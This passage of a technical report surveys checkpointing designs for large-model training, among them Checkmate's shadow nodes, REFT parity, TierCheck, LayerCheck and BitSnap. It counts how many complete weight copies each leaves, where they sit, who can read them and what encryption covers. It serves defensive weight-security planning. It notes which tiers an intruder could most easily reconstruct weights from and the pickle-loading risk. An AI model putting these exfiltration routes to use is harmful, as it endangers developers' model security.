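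Checkpointless training can also put copies in host memory. One setting moves the in-memory checkpoint there to free up GPU memory. It is off by default but on in AWS's main example, which is for fine-tuning methods that train a small set of added weights and leave the original model unchanged. For these methods, the software saves the original weights in memory once and keeps them after a recovery for reuse.

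### How Checkmate builds a copy from gradients

Checkmate, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tufts University, keeps a live copy of the model on separate machines that have CPUs but no GPUs. Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, in *Checkmate* (2026), call these machines shadow nodes. Applying the same gradients to the same state always produces the same new state, so a shadow node that starts with the current model needs only the gradients from each step to calculate the new weights.

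In data-parallel training, the GPUs already send these gradients to each other. Checkmate duplicates them on the way:

1. The GPUs average their gradients, then pass chunks of the result around a ring until every GPU has all of them. Each chunk crosses the network several times, so the training software tags only one transmission of each.
2. The network switch sends every tagged packet both to the next GPU and to a shadow node.
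3. The shadow node reassembles the chunks and matches them to the model's layers.
4. Its CPU runs the optimizer, which updates the weights, momentum and variance.

The tags have to be spread across rounds to avoid overloading the shadow node. With four GPUs, four chunks travel around the ring in three rounds. If every GPU tagged its chunk in the first round, all four would reach the shadow node at once. Instead, the first GPU tags one chunk in the first round, and the last GPU tags one in each round. The shadow node therefore receives at most two chunks at a time, which its two network connections can handle.

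### Why training does not pause

Checkmate has the switch duplicate gradient packets in hardware instead of copying anything out of GPU memory. The GPUs send the same gradients as usual, with one extra bit to mark the packets to duplicate. The shadow nodes then make their update while the GPUs work on the next step.

This works only if the shadow nodes keep up with training. If they fall behind, the network makes the sender wait so that no gradients are lost, and training could slow down. Adam updates each parameter independently, so an operator can divide the work among more shadow nodes. In the tests, one 28-core machine updated a model with 6.7 billion parameters in about 0.5 seconds, and four machines took 0.18 seconds.

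At the one-machine rate, updating the reference run's 100 billion parameters would take about 7.5 seconds, well within its 62-second step. Memory is a tighter limit, because the test machines had 256 GB each and the run would need at least six of them to hold its 1.2 TB of state plus the incoming gradients.

An operator could instead use one server with 2 TB of memory, if it had enough network capacity. This would be simpler to run, but a single machine outside the training job would always have a complete, current copy of the weights.

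### The hardware Checkmate needs

Checkmate needs switches that can identify and duplicate tagged packets, and two extra network links for each data-parallel group, however many GPUs the group has. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, in 128 groups, would require 256 extra links and up to 128 shadow nodes. They put the total cost at about $1.7 million, roughly the price of seven H100 servers, or 0.3 percent of the cost of the training cluster.

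Checkmate would be much less cost-effective for the reference run. It doesn't yet support ZeRO or FSDP, so suppose the run splits its model over 64 GPUs and trains two replicas. The run would then have 64 groups of only two GPUs each and need 128 extra links, one for every GPU.

The reference run also uses rented Amazon machines, and cloud customers can't normally program the provider's switches, so Amazon would have to offer this function itself.

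Supporting ZeRO and FSDP would take more than a software update, because under these methods the network carries updated weights but never the full averaged gradients. The switch could send those weights to the shadow nodes, which would have to calculate the gradients from them and update the optimizer state. For Adam, this means solving a quadratic equation with two possible answers, so the GPUs would have to send extra information to identify the right one. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave this to future work.

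### Checkmate's test results

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Checkmate on 12 machines with A100 GPUs and up to four shadow nodes, using models with up to 13 billion parameters. Over 1,000 steps, training was as fast with a checkpoint at every step as with none.

| Compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| PyTorch asynchronous saves, every step | Checkmate trained language models 6.5 times as fast on average |
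| PyTorch asynchronous saves, every 20 steps | PyTorch was only 5 percent slower on average |
| CheckFreq | Checkmate made 5 to 34.5 times as many checkpoints |
| Gemini, every step | Checkmate trained 2.2 times as fast on average |

Wang and colleagues found no slowdown when Gemini saved at every step, but these tests used much smaller models with shorter steps and a 100-gigabit network. Gemini also ran with ZeRO stage 3, which makes each step longer even without checkpoints, so saving doesn't account for the whole difference.

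To check that the copies were correct, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained an image model for 500 steps and restored it from a shadow node at every second step. Its training error exactly matched that of an uninterrupted run, and the weights matched to eight decimal places. They don't report the same test for a language model.

Checkmate's savings for very large runs come from a simulation and depend on how long an ordinary save stops training. For the 54-day Llama 3 run, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume each save stops training for 1.2 seconds. Even with the best interval between saves, the run would waste over 300,000 GPU-hours on saves and repeated work, compared with 4,367 for Checkmate. If each save stopped training for only 0.01 seconds, Checkmate would save about 24,000 GPU-hours. At the paper's prices, those hours are worth about $268,000, while the shadow nodes would cost $212,000. But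 to keep its waste that low, the ordinary system would have to save about every 15 seconds, which few storage systems could manage.

### Why a run with live replicas still needs old checkpoints

Live replicas protect against the loss of a machine but not a bad update. Google expected silent data corruption, in which hardware miscalculates without reporting an error, to affect Gemini's training every week or two. In data-parallel training, one GPU's wrong gradient enters the average, so every replica makes the same wrong update. Checkmate's shadow nodes would apply it too. To undo the update, the developer needs a checkpoint from before the error.

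Checkmate's copy also disappears if the shadow nodes lose power. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the copy in memory and don't describe a schedule for writing it to remote storage. In their tests, every system wrote to a dummy file system that discards the data. A shadow node could upload its state without involving the GPUs. But in the reference run, the upload would take 8 minutes and the state would change every 62 seconds, so the shadow nodes would first need to make a staging copy.

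Checkmate currently works only when data parallelism already keeps more than one copy of the full state on the GPUs. Such a run could also recover from the loss of a single machine by using another GPU replica, as HyperPod does. The shadow copy is most useful when the whole job crashes and GPU memory is lost.

### The count for the reference run

Both designs let a run save fewer checkpoints, but they add live copies. With a save every 500 steps, the reference run would leave 167 checkpoints in remote storage after 60 days and have one complete copy in GPU memory. If live replicas handled most failures, the operator might save only once a day and leave 60 checkpoints. The run would then have two live copies with checkpointless training, or three with Checkmate. Access to eight machines, rather than 16, would be enough to obtain a live copy.

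Both tables assume daily saves and no deletion. They leave out the temporary staging copies that those saves need.

The first row for HyperPod checkpointless training assumes that each group of eight machines divides the full state evenly. NeMo can leave more copies of the 16-bit weights, because it splits them only through model parallelism. If it split the model over 16 GPUs, each pair of machines would hold a complete copy, as the second row shows. That layout would require GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory.

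| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, even division | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2 | 8 | one step, 62 seconds |
| GPU memory, NeMo with the model on 16 GPUs | 16 | 1/2 of the 16-bit weights (100 GB), plus 1/8 of the saved state | 8 | 2 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, if the customer turns on offloading | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | up to 2 | 8 | not stated; the software deletes it after a recovery |
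| Remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 60 by the end of the run | none: the store has every shard | until someone deletes it |

For Checkmate, the table assumes two replicas of the model, each split over 64 GPUs, and eight shadow nodes with 256 GB of memory each.

| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
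|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2 | 8 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, shadow nodes | 8 outside the training job | 1/8 (150 GB) | 1 | 8 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Remote storage, if the operator adds daily saves | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 60 by the end of the run | none: the store has every shard | until someone deletes it |

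## Parity, layer-wise and compressed checkpoints that store partial copies

Live replicas, like Gemini's peer replicas, protect a run by keeping at least one more full copy of its state. Other systems try to get similar protection from less data by storing parity, small updates to an older checkpoint, only the layers that have changed, or compressed numbers. They often leave just as many complete copies of the weights, because the operator has to keep the older data that the small saves depend on.

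### How parity replaces a second copy

Parity is extra data calculated from several shards, which lets the surviving machines recompute a missing one. The simplest calculation is exclusive or (XOR). It compares the bits in the same position and gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Here three machines hold shards of four bits each, and a fourth holds their XOR:

| Machine | Contents |
|---|---|
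| 1 | 1011 |
| 2 | 0110 |
| 3 | 1100 |
| 4, parity | 0001 |

If machine 2 fails, the XOR of the other three values is 0110, which is the lost shard. The four machines store a third more data than the shards alone. Full replication would store twice as much as the shards alone to survive the same failure.

A code with k data units and r parity units takes (k + r)/k times the original space, and any k of the k + r units are enough to rebuild everything (Liu, Kosaian and Rashmi, *ECRM*, 2021). The parity must be updated whenever the weights change, and ECRM, a system for training recommendation models, does this continuously. For one large model, training with ECRM took 4 percent longer than with no protection, while training with ordinary checkpoints took 33.4 percent longer.

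An intruder can also use parity to reconstruct the model. In the example, they could steal it from any three of the four machines, instead of needing machines 1, 2 and 3. The parity value alone is useless to them, because many different sets of shards would produce it.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses parity against a smaller fault, in which part of a GPU's memory becomes unreadable but the GPU still works. When a training process fails, Leto leaves the training state in GPU memory for a standby process to take over, and rebuilds any unreadable parts from parity in host memory. On an A100 GPU, surviving the loss of 16 memory pages in every 2 GiB takes 16 pages of parity, or about 1.6 percent of the data. In the reference run, that would be 1.2 GB per machine, far too little to rebuild the weights without the GPUs. Leto still affects an inventory, because it keeps the weights in GPU memory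 after a crash that would normally clear them.

### How REFT protects snapshots without using the network

REFT, the system described in *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing*, creates its redundancy from data that each machine already has. It is designed for runs that split a model into pipeline stages and train several data-parallel replicas. Suppose machines A, B, C and D hold identical copies of one stage. Each saves a different quarter of it to host memory, and REFT can then protect the quarters in three ways:

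- Each machine also saves another machine's quarter from its own GPUs. This doubles the size of the snapshot.
- Each machine saves parity. A's GPUs take a third of B's quarter, a third of C's and a third of D's, and calculate their XOR. The other machines do the same with different thirds. The parity on each machine is a third of the size of its own quarter.
- Under ZeRO stage 1, the machines no longer have each other's optimizer state, but they do have the gradients. Each machine therefore keeps a copy of another's optimizer state in host memory and updates it there.

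REFT first copies data to host memory while a GPU waits for another pipeline stage. If these waits are too short, it also copies while the GPU computes, and it copies during communication only as a last resort.

Gemini's developers rejected erasure coding because they thought it would require too much computation. In REFT's tests, GPUs calculated parity 12 to 15 times as fast as they copied snapshots, so computation no longer seems to be the obstacle. But REFT's method works only if each machine already has the other machines' data. Under ZeRO stage 3, the machines would first have to send each other their shards.

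On Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs, REFT protected a 34-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 512 GPUs at every step. Redundant copying lengthened a step from 6.26 to 6.32 seconds, and recomputing the optimizer state lengthened it from 6.59 to 6.63 seconds. The paper's abstract calls this zero overhead. In a test on 128 V100 GPUs, loading a checkpoint took 9.27 seconds from a shared file system, 0.84 seconds from redundant copies and 0.75 seconds with parity.

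Copies and XOR parity lose no information. The paper does not test how well a model trains after a recovery, on the grounds that the method is lossless. Such a test would have been useful for the recomputed optimizer state, since CPUs and GPUs may round differently.

REFT still saves to shared storage in case several machines fail together. In a reliability model of a run on 3,072 devices, one save to shared storage every 16.22 days was enough, compared with one every half day without REFT. Over 60 days, that would leave 3 checkpoints there instead of about 120. The model assumes that machines fail independently, and according to the paper, real failure rates could be higher than those in the model.

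### Why peer replication was slow in REFT's tests

REFT's developers avoided the network because sending replicas between machines took up to 6.63 times as long as a training step. They measured this with synthetic Llama-2 models on 8 to 32 AMD MI250X GPUs. Wang and colleagues, however, found no slowdown when Gemini sent replicas at every step.

Both results can be right, because the tests used different hardware and divided the work differently. Gemini's main test had long steps and a fast network, and ZeRO stage 3 left each machine only a sixteenth of the state to send. With plain data parallelism and pipeline stages, each machine holds a much larger share of the state, and the network also carries results between stages. Steps can also be much shorter, as in REFT's Frontier tests.

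How a run divided its work also affected the first copy into host memory. On 96 V100 GPUs, existing methods slowed training by 1 percent with data parallelism alone, but by 22 percent with a larger model and mixed parallelism.

*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey that covers Gemini and an earlier version of REFT, describes such systems as saving more often without performance penalties. That description is too general because the slowdown depends on the layout and network of each run, so an operator would have to measure it.

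### Full and differential checkpoints in TierCheck

TierCheck saves a small update at every step and a full checkpoint much less often. Han and colleagues call the full ones base checkpoints and the updates differential checkpoints. The system works as follows with its default settings:

1. At every step, each GPU compresses its gradients. For large tensors, it keeps roughly the largest 1 percent of the values. For small ones, it keeps every value but rounds it to 8 bits.
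2. TierCheck groups the updates from five steps and stores them in local memory, in a neighbouring machine's memory and, later, in remote storage.
3. Every 50 steps, it saves a base checkpoint to local memory. It sends this to the neighbour in chunks of up to 256 MiB and uploads it in the background.
4. When every machine's part of the new base has reached remote storage, a coordinator tells all the machines to delete the older data.

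To recover, each machine loads the latest base from the nearest place that still has it, then applies the saved gradients in order. For a 20-billion-parameter model, replaying 100 steps took 16.6 seconds, compared with 239 seconds to train them again.

The machines wait for the coordinator because they finish at different times. Suppose a fast machine saves a new base and immediately deletes the old base and its updates, while a slower machine is still uploading its part. If the fast machine then fails, the new base is incomplete in remote storage and some updates to the old base are missing. The run might have to restart from the old base alone.

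TierCheck keeps its storage use bounded by deleting old data. In the 20-billion-parameter test, remote storage held 228 GiB after a clean-up and grew to 342 GiB before the next base checkpoint. It briefly reached 570 GiB while it held both the old and new bases. Scaled proportionally to the reference run, these figures become 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0 TB. The published deletion rules do not mention old base checkpoints in remote storage, but the fall to 228 GiB implies that TierCheck also deletes them.

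Each machine's memory held between 57 and 228 GiB. The lower figure is the size of one shard, but each machine also stores its neighbour's shard, so the measurement may cover only one of the two memory tiers. On these figures, the reference run would need 75 to 300 GB per machine, or up to 600 GB if the measurement left out one tier.

### TierCheck's results on 16 GPUs

Han and colleagues tested TierCheck on four machines with four A800 GPUs each. Training 40-billion-parameter models with a checkpoint at every step took 10.7 to 15.1 percent longer than training without checkpoints. The paper's introduction claims 62.8 to 82.7 percent less overhead than systems such as CheckFreq and Gemini, but the detailed results show 68.2 to 82.7 percent less than CheckFreq and 52.3 to 60.8 percent less than Gemini.

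The recovery times for a 20-billion-parameter GPT-2 model were:

| System | Software failure | Loss of a machine | Loss of a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCheck | 8.8 s | 18.4 s | 23.9 s |
| Gemini, as rebuilt by Han and colleagues | 33.3 s | 33.3 s | 33.3 s |
| DataStates-LLM | 35.9 s | 35.9 s | 35.9 s |
| CheckFreq | 60.5 s | 60.5 s | 60.5 s |

Across this model and a BERT model of the same size, TierCheck recovered 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as the other systems after software failures and 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast after losing a machine.

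The comparison with Gemini does not fairly test recovery from memory. Han and colleagues had no access to Gemini's code, and their version writes its memory buffers to the shared file system after a failure and reads them back. Gemini reads from another machine's memory, which took under 3 seconds. The times also exclude restarting the training program, which took minutes in Gemini's tests, so saving 15 to 25 seconds would make little difference to total recovery time.

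Saving was probably harder on the small test bed than it would be in a large run, since 16 GPUs had to save the state of up to 40 billion parameters and the steps lasted only a few seconds. However, the test bed provides little evidence about coordination among thousands of GPUs. All four machines counted as one rack, so the rack test simulated a power cut to the whole cluster.

TierCheck's base checkpoints are exact, but replaying compressed gradients only approximates the lost state. Han and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and stopping the run about every 3,000 steps. The training error stayed close to that of an uninterrupted run and ended slightly lower. They argue that larger models would tolerate the compression at least as well, but did not test this. An operator who needed an exact restart could use the base alone, which in the reference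 run would mean repeating 26 minutes of work on average.

### Saving only the layers that changed

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, save a layer only when its weights have changed enough. Their system is for post-training, when a developer adapts an already trained model and most weights change slowly. At each step, it measures how much layer ℓ has changed:

u = mean(|W(t) − W(t−1)|) / mean(|W(t−1)|)

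W(t) is the layer's weights after step t. LayerCheck adds up u over the steps since it last saved the layer. When the total reaches about 0.001, it saves the layer's weights and optimizer state and resets the total to zero. This threshold rises and falls with the learning rate, and is ten times higher for the embedding layer, which turns word fragments into numbers. LayerCheck also saves any layer it hasn't saved for 1,000 steps.

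After the first 200 steps, LayerCheck saves one full checkpoint. To recover, it takes the newest saved version of each layer and continues from the step at which the run failed. Suppose a model has four layers and the run has made three saves:

| Save | Layers in it |
|---|---|
| 1, full | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A, D |

The recovered model has A and D from the third save, B from the second and C from the first. An ordinary rule of keeping the two newest saves would delete the only copy of C.

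LayerCheck restores a model from parts saved at different training steps, so the result is a combination of weights that never existed together during training. GoCkpt, from Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by bringing the parts up to the same step.

Sun and colleagues compared the amounts written while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B for 1,692 steps. LowDiff, another system in the comparison, saves compressed gradients.

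| Method | Saves | Average size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint at every step | 1,692 | 107 GB | 180 TB |
| LowDiff | 930 | 20.7 GB | 19.3 TB |
| LayerCheck | 277 | 4.35 GB | 1.2 TB |

Few operators would save a full checkpoint at every step, so the first row is an extreme baseline. LayerCheck's 1.2 TB would hold 11 full checkpoints, or one about every 150 steps. After a failure, a run that saved that often would recover an exact state and repeat 75 steps on average. LayerCheck repeats no steps, but the state it restores is 106 steps old on average.

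To test the effect of this mixture, Sun and colleagues stopped the Qwen run three times, first when the saved layers were oldest on average. The final training error was within 0.54 percent of an uninterrupted run's. They also stopped and resumed runs with three models on two datasets, and no score on seven benchmarks fell by more than one point. These results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but the models had at most about 7 billion parameters and all the tests ran on one machine with eight GPUs. The paper's mathematical argument that training still converges assumes a convex error function, which language models don't have.

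In pre-training, the weights usually change faster, so LayerCheck would save layers more often and the reduction in data would be smaller.

### Compressed snapshots in BitSnap

BitSnap compresses the 16-bit weights without loss and the optimizer data with some loss. It saves a base checkpoint, and each later save stores the differences for the weights that have changed from the base, plus a mask with one bit per weight to mark which ones they are. If a fraction c of the weights has changed, this takes 1/8 + 2c bytes per weight instead of 2. At 15 percent changed, the weights take up about a fifth of their original size. The smallest possible size is a sixteenth of the original, which the system nearly reached one step after a base checkpoint. When more than 93.75 percent of the weights have changed, the method saves no space.

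For the 32-bit data, BitSnap sorts the values in each tensor into up to 16 groups and rounds each value to one of 256 levels within its group. Each value then takes 1.5 bytes instead of 4. This data includes the master copy of the weights, so every save also contains a rounded copy of the entire model, even if its list of changed weights is short.

BitSnap keeps snapshots from several steps in shared memory in case the newest is damaged. In one example from the paper, a run saves every 20 steps, and one GPU fails to finish its part of the step-100 snapshot. All the GPUs then go back to the step-80 snapshot, which is still in memory. *BitSnap* doesn't describe copying snapshots to other machines, so this doesn't help if a whole machine fails.

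The developers tested both kinds of compression on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium. With compressed 16-bit weights, the training error over 500 steps matched the uncompressed run. After a restart from rounded optimizer data, the error differed by about 4.5 percent. The developers call this a small loss of precision, but an operator of an expensive run might disagree. The rounded master weights would probably work as a model by themselves, since many models run well with 8-bit weights, but the developers didn't test this.

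### When a small save is a complete copy

A save can be small because it has only part of the model, or because it describes the whole model in fewer bytes. An inventory has to treat these cases differently:

- REFT's parity is only a part. It can replace one missing shard when all the others in its group are available.
- A TierCheck update is only a part, and has gradients instead of weights. Together with the base it gives a complete and more recent model, but someone who has the base already has a usable model.
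- A LayerCheck save usually has one or two layers. The complete model exists as long as the store has at least one version of every layer.
- A BitSnap save is probably a complete copy even without its base, because of the rounded master weights. With the base, it gives the exact 16-bit weights.

Sun and colleagues state that each checkpoint in LayerCheck's tests also stored a 16-bit copy of the model's weights for evaluation. A full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model would be about 15 GB, so the average checkpoint size of 4.35 GB must either exclude this copy or include it only for the saved layers. If a system did add the full copy to each partial checkpoint, every checkpoint would contain a complete, runnable model.

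The next table compares the bytes with the copies for the reference run. The LayerCheck row applies the Qwen proportions to fine-tuning the reference run's model for 1,692 steps. BitSnap also saves the 16-bit weights, so its uncompressed checkpoint would be 1.4 TB. The BitSnap row assumes memory holds a base snapshot and two later ones, each with 15 percent of the weights changed. The copies in the fourth column share no data.

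| Design | What it stores | Bytes stored | Separate complete copies | Versions someone could rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leto | parity in host memory | about 19 GB | 0 | 0 |
| REFT, groups of four machines | one snapshot with parity, in host memory | 1.6 TB | 1 | 1 |
| TierCheck, just before a new base | base and 50 updates, in remote storage | 1.8 TB | 1 | 1 exact, 50 approximate |
| LayerCheck | all saves, in remote storage | 13.6 TB | at least 2 | about 277, most of them mixtures |
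| BitSnap | base and two later snapshots, in shared memory | 1.6 TB | 3, counting rounded weights | 3 |

REFT, TierCheck and BitSnap store similar amounts here, but deleting the weights takes different steps. Deleting TierCheck's base checkpoint removes the only full set of weights from remote storage, while deleting BitSnap's still leaves two models with rounded weights.

### The count for the reference run

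The table assumes that REFT uses four data-parallel replicas, each split over four machines, and saves to memory at every step. That layout would need GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory. The other designs use the reference run's ZeRO stage 3 layout. The TierCheck rows assume a base every 50 steps, and the LayerCheck row assumes that nobody deletes saves.

With REFT, an intruder who could read only host memory would need three machines from each group of four, or 12 in total. GPU memory is an easier target, because the GPUs in four machines hold a whole replica.

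| Design and tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFT, GPU memory | 16 | 1/4 (300 GB) | 4 | 4 | one step, 62 seconds |
| REFT, host memory | 16 | 1/16 and parity (100 GB per snapshot) | 1 valid; up to 2 during a save | 12 | about two steps, 124 seconds |
| REFT, remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 3 after 60 days, at the modelled interval | none: the store has every shard | until someone deletes it |
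| Other three designs, GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| TierCheck, host memory | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB), plus updates | 2; up to 4 during an upload | 8 | about 1 hour |
| TierCheck, remote storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB), plus updates | 1; 2 at the end of an upload | none: the store has every shard | about 52 minutes |
| LayerCheck, remote storage | none in the cluster | every layer, in several versions (13.6 TB) | at least 2 | none: the store has every layer | until someone deletes it |
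| BitSnap, shared memory | 16 | 1/16 of each of three snapshots (102 GB) | 3 | 16 | not stated; depends on how many snapshots the run keeps |
| BitSnap, storage | none in the cluster, if remote | the whole compressed state (0.49 to 0.65 TB per checkpoint) | 1 for each checkpoint kept | none: the store has every shard | until someone deletes it |

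## Who can read each tier and what removes the data

Every save, full or partial, can be read by some accounts until something removes it. The earlier tables give the fewest machines an intruder would need for a complete copy, but that number doesn't matter for people who already have rights across the cluster. An administrator who can log in to all 16 machines of the reference run can read every shard, with or without peer replicas.

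### Accounts with permission to read the weights

The table lists who can normally read each tier. A daemon is a program that runs permanently in the background, such as those that manage checkpoints for Google's and Amazon's services.

| Tier | Programs | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | training process | machine's administrator |
| Host memory and RAM disk | training process, background checkpoint process, checkpoint daemon | machine's administrator |
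| Peer replica | checkpoint software on the machine that stores the replica | that machine's administrator |
| Local drive | training process, any program with access to the checkpoint folder | machine's administrator |
| Remote storage | checkpoint service, evaluation and fine-tuning jobs, often the training process | storage administrator, anyone the access policy admits |

Remote storage usually has the most readers, because jobs outside the training cluster also need the weights. Amazon and Google set up this access differently. In Amazon's HyperPod, the training program uploads its own checkpoints, so AWS requires the training pod (a group of containers that run together) to have read and write permission for checkpoints in S3. The program can load older checkpoints as well as the latest.

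In Google's service, the Replicator uploads the backups to a bucket. Google Cloud tells customers to grant the checkpoint service's own account access to that bucket. The training program reads and writes only the RAM disk, so in principle it needs no access to the backups. Customers can also give a read-only role to the Compute Engine default service account. Every machine in the project that runs under that account could then read the backups, including machines unrelated to training. A separate account for evaluation jobs would keep access narrower.

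Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes how Kubeflow Trainer, a tool for running training jobs on Kubernetes, gives training pods the keys to the S3 bucket. It puts the keys in environment variables, where any code in the pod can use them. Red Hat lists access from any cluster and sharing with collaborators as advantages of storing checkpoints in S3. Checkpoints on a cluster's shared volume are available only within one project area of that cluster.

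Write access to checkpoints can matter as much as read access. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that the S3 bucket becomes part of the cluster's trust boundary. HyperPod loads checkpoints with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so a malicious file in the bucket could affect the training machines. AWS advises customers to restrict the bucket to users and roles associated with the training cluster and to log access.

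This advice is hard to follow when other jobs need the checkpoints. ByteDance counted the jobs that resharded checkpoints, and evaluation jobs outnumbered resumed pre-training runs by more than ten to one. A read-only role would let such jobs load the weights but not change files that the training cluster might load later.

### A memory service that other programs can use

HyperPod's checkpoint daemon also works with LMCache, open-source software that stores intermediate results during inference so a model doesn't have to recompute them. LMCache's *SageMaker Hyperpod* tells users to turn on tiered storage by following AWS's checkpointing guide. The daemon then gives LMCache access to shared memory on the host. LMCache contacts the daemon through port 9200, which AWS also lists as a checkpointing port.

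On a cluster that both trains and serves models, one daemon could therefore manage both checkpoints and inference data. LMCache has its own named storage area, but neither its guide nor AWS's explains how the daemon separates one program's data from another's, or whether checkpoints use the same block of shared memory as inference data. An operator could avoid the problem by training and serving models on separate clusters.

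LMCache connects to the daemon without encryption unless the user turns on HTTPS, although in the example setup this traffic stays on one machine. AWS restricts network access to the daemon's ports by default and recommends keeping those restrictions.

### What memory encryption covers

With ordinary memory encryption, the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it when a program reads it back. This helps against someone with physical access to the memory, but not against a process with permission to read the data. The training process, the checkpoint daemon and the machine's administrator can all read the weights unencrypted.

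Some machines lack this protection. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists always-on memory encryption for Amazon's Graviton2 and later processors, and for the third and fourth generations of Intel's Xeon Scalable and AMD's EPYC processors. The reference run's machines match Amazon's P4d type, which has second-generation Xeon processors, so the staging copies and peer replicas on them would probably be unencrypted in memory.

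Confidential computing also protects data from whoever runs the physical machine. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted with its own temporary key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this design treats system administrators and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) as untrusted.

NVIDIA introduced the GPU version with its Hopper generation, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The older A100 GPUs in the reference run can't use it. On a newer machine, a checkpoint would take this route:

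1. The GPU encrypts its part of the state and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory outside the protected virtual machine.
2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, decrypts the data and places it in protected memory as the staging copy.
3. The checkpoint software writes the staging copy to a drive, another machine or a bucket.

Software on the host can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer holds only encrypted data. Some newer systems don't need the buffer, because the CPU and GPU can encrypt the link between them directly.

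The last step takes the weights out of the protected memory, so the copy needs separate protection. The checkpoint software could encrypt the files before they leave the virtual machine, which would keep them unreadable to the host and the storage service. It would also need a safe way to give the key to later jobs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a method for inference, in which the virtual machine receives the key to decrypt the model only after a remote service checks that the GPU and virtual machine are in a known, unmodified state. An evaluation job could obtain the key to a checkpoint in the same way.

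Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from the customer's own administrators if they have full rights inside the virtual machine. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing company, points out that the GPU also has to work on unencrypted data. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks direct access to its memory from outside.

On machines with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers a protection mode that covers all eight but doesn't encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them. The newer B200 and B300 GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

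In NVIDIA's inference tests on B300 GPUs, confidential computing lowered throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3 percent for inference on B200 GPUs with a well-configured system, and 30 to 40 percent with standard inference software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both sets of results come from companies with an interest in the technology.

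These figures may not apply to a training run that saves often, because every checkpoint copies the weights back to host memory, which inference rarely does. NVIDIA also warns that confidential mode reduces CPU-GPU bandwidth, which could slow the staging copy.

### Whether traffic between peers is encrypted

Peer replicas cross the network, and the checkpoint software generally leaves their encryption to the network hardware. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that, for performance reasons, the library's distributed communication features include no authorization and send messages unencrypted. They are intended only for trusted internal networks.

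The NVIDIA Resiliency Extension exchanges replicas between PyTorch ranks, and NVIDIA's usage guide mentions neither encryption nor access control. Google Cloud's setup manual doesn't describe encryption between Replicators, and AWS's security page for HyperPod lists the daemon's ports without specifying whether the daemon encrypts what it sends.

On AWS, the network hardware automatically encrypts traffic between many types of machine, including P4d and newer GPU machines, without slowing the network. This works only if both machines are in the same region and in the same or directly connected private networks, and the traffic doesn't pass through a device such as a load balancer. In the reference run, a replica would therefore be encrypted on its way to another machine but probably not in that machine's memory.

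According to AWS's *Data protection*, a guide to high-performance computing, this encryption also covers traffic that uses EFA, Amazon's fast network adapter for large clusters, and connections to Amazon's managed Lustre file system. Customers can also have AWS block unencrypted traffic within a private network, which AWS calls "enforce mode." AWS offers a monitoring mode as well.

### Encryption on drives and in buckets

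AWS encrypts the solid-state drives inside its rented machines with a key that exists only in the machine's hardware. Customers can't turn this encryption off or supply their own key, and AWS staff can't access the key. The encryption protects the data if someone removes the drive, but while the machine is running, any program with permission to open a checkpoint file can read it. A company that trains on its own machines has to set up drive encryption itself.

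Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage encrypt stored files by default, but decrypt them for any account with permission to read them. A customer can also require separate permission to use the encryption key before an account can read the files.

Cluster software may still give that permission to more people than the customer intended. AWS warns in its high-performance computing guide that users of a cluster can decrypt stored data through the permissions attached to the cluster. Two research teams that share a cluster could therefore read each other's checkpoints, even though every file is encrypted. AWS recommends separate clusters with different keys for groups that shouldn't see each other's data.

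### What ends each copy

The next table shows which events normally end access to a copy. "Stays" means someone with the right permissions can still access the copy.

| Copy | Next save | Training process exits | Machine reboots | Customer terminates the cloud machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live weights in GPU memory | stays; each training step changes them | ends | ends | ends |
| Staging buffer in host memory | ends, if the program reuses the buffer | ends | ends | ends |
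| RAM disk, including peer replicas | ends once the new checkpoint is complete | stays | ends | ends |
| Local drive | ends if the software deletes old files | stays | stays | ends on Amazon's built-in drives |
| Remote storage | stays unless the program deletes it | stays | stays | stays |

Some systems deliberately keep data in memory after a process ends. Leto preserves GPU memory after a process fails, and a staging buffer in shared memory can outlast the process that filled it. When machines store replicas of each other's shards, terminating one machine doesn't remove its shard from a partner's memory, so an operator has to clear every machine that stored a replica.

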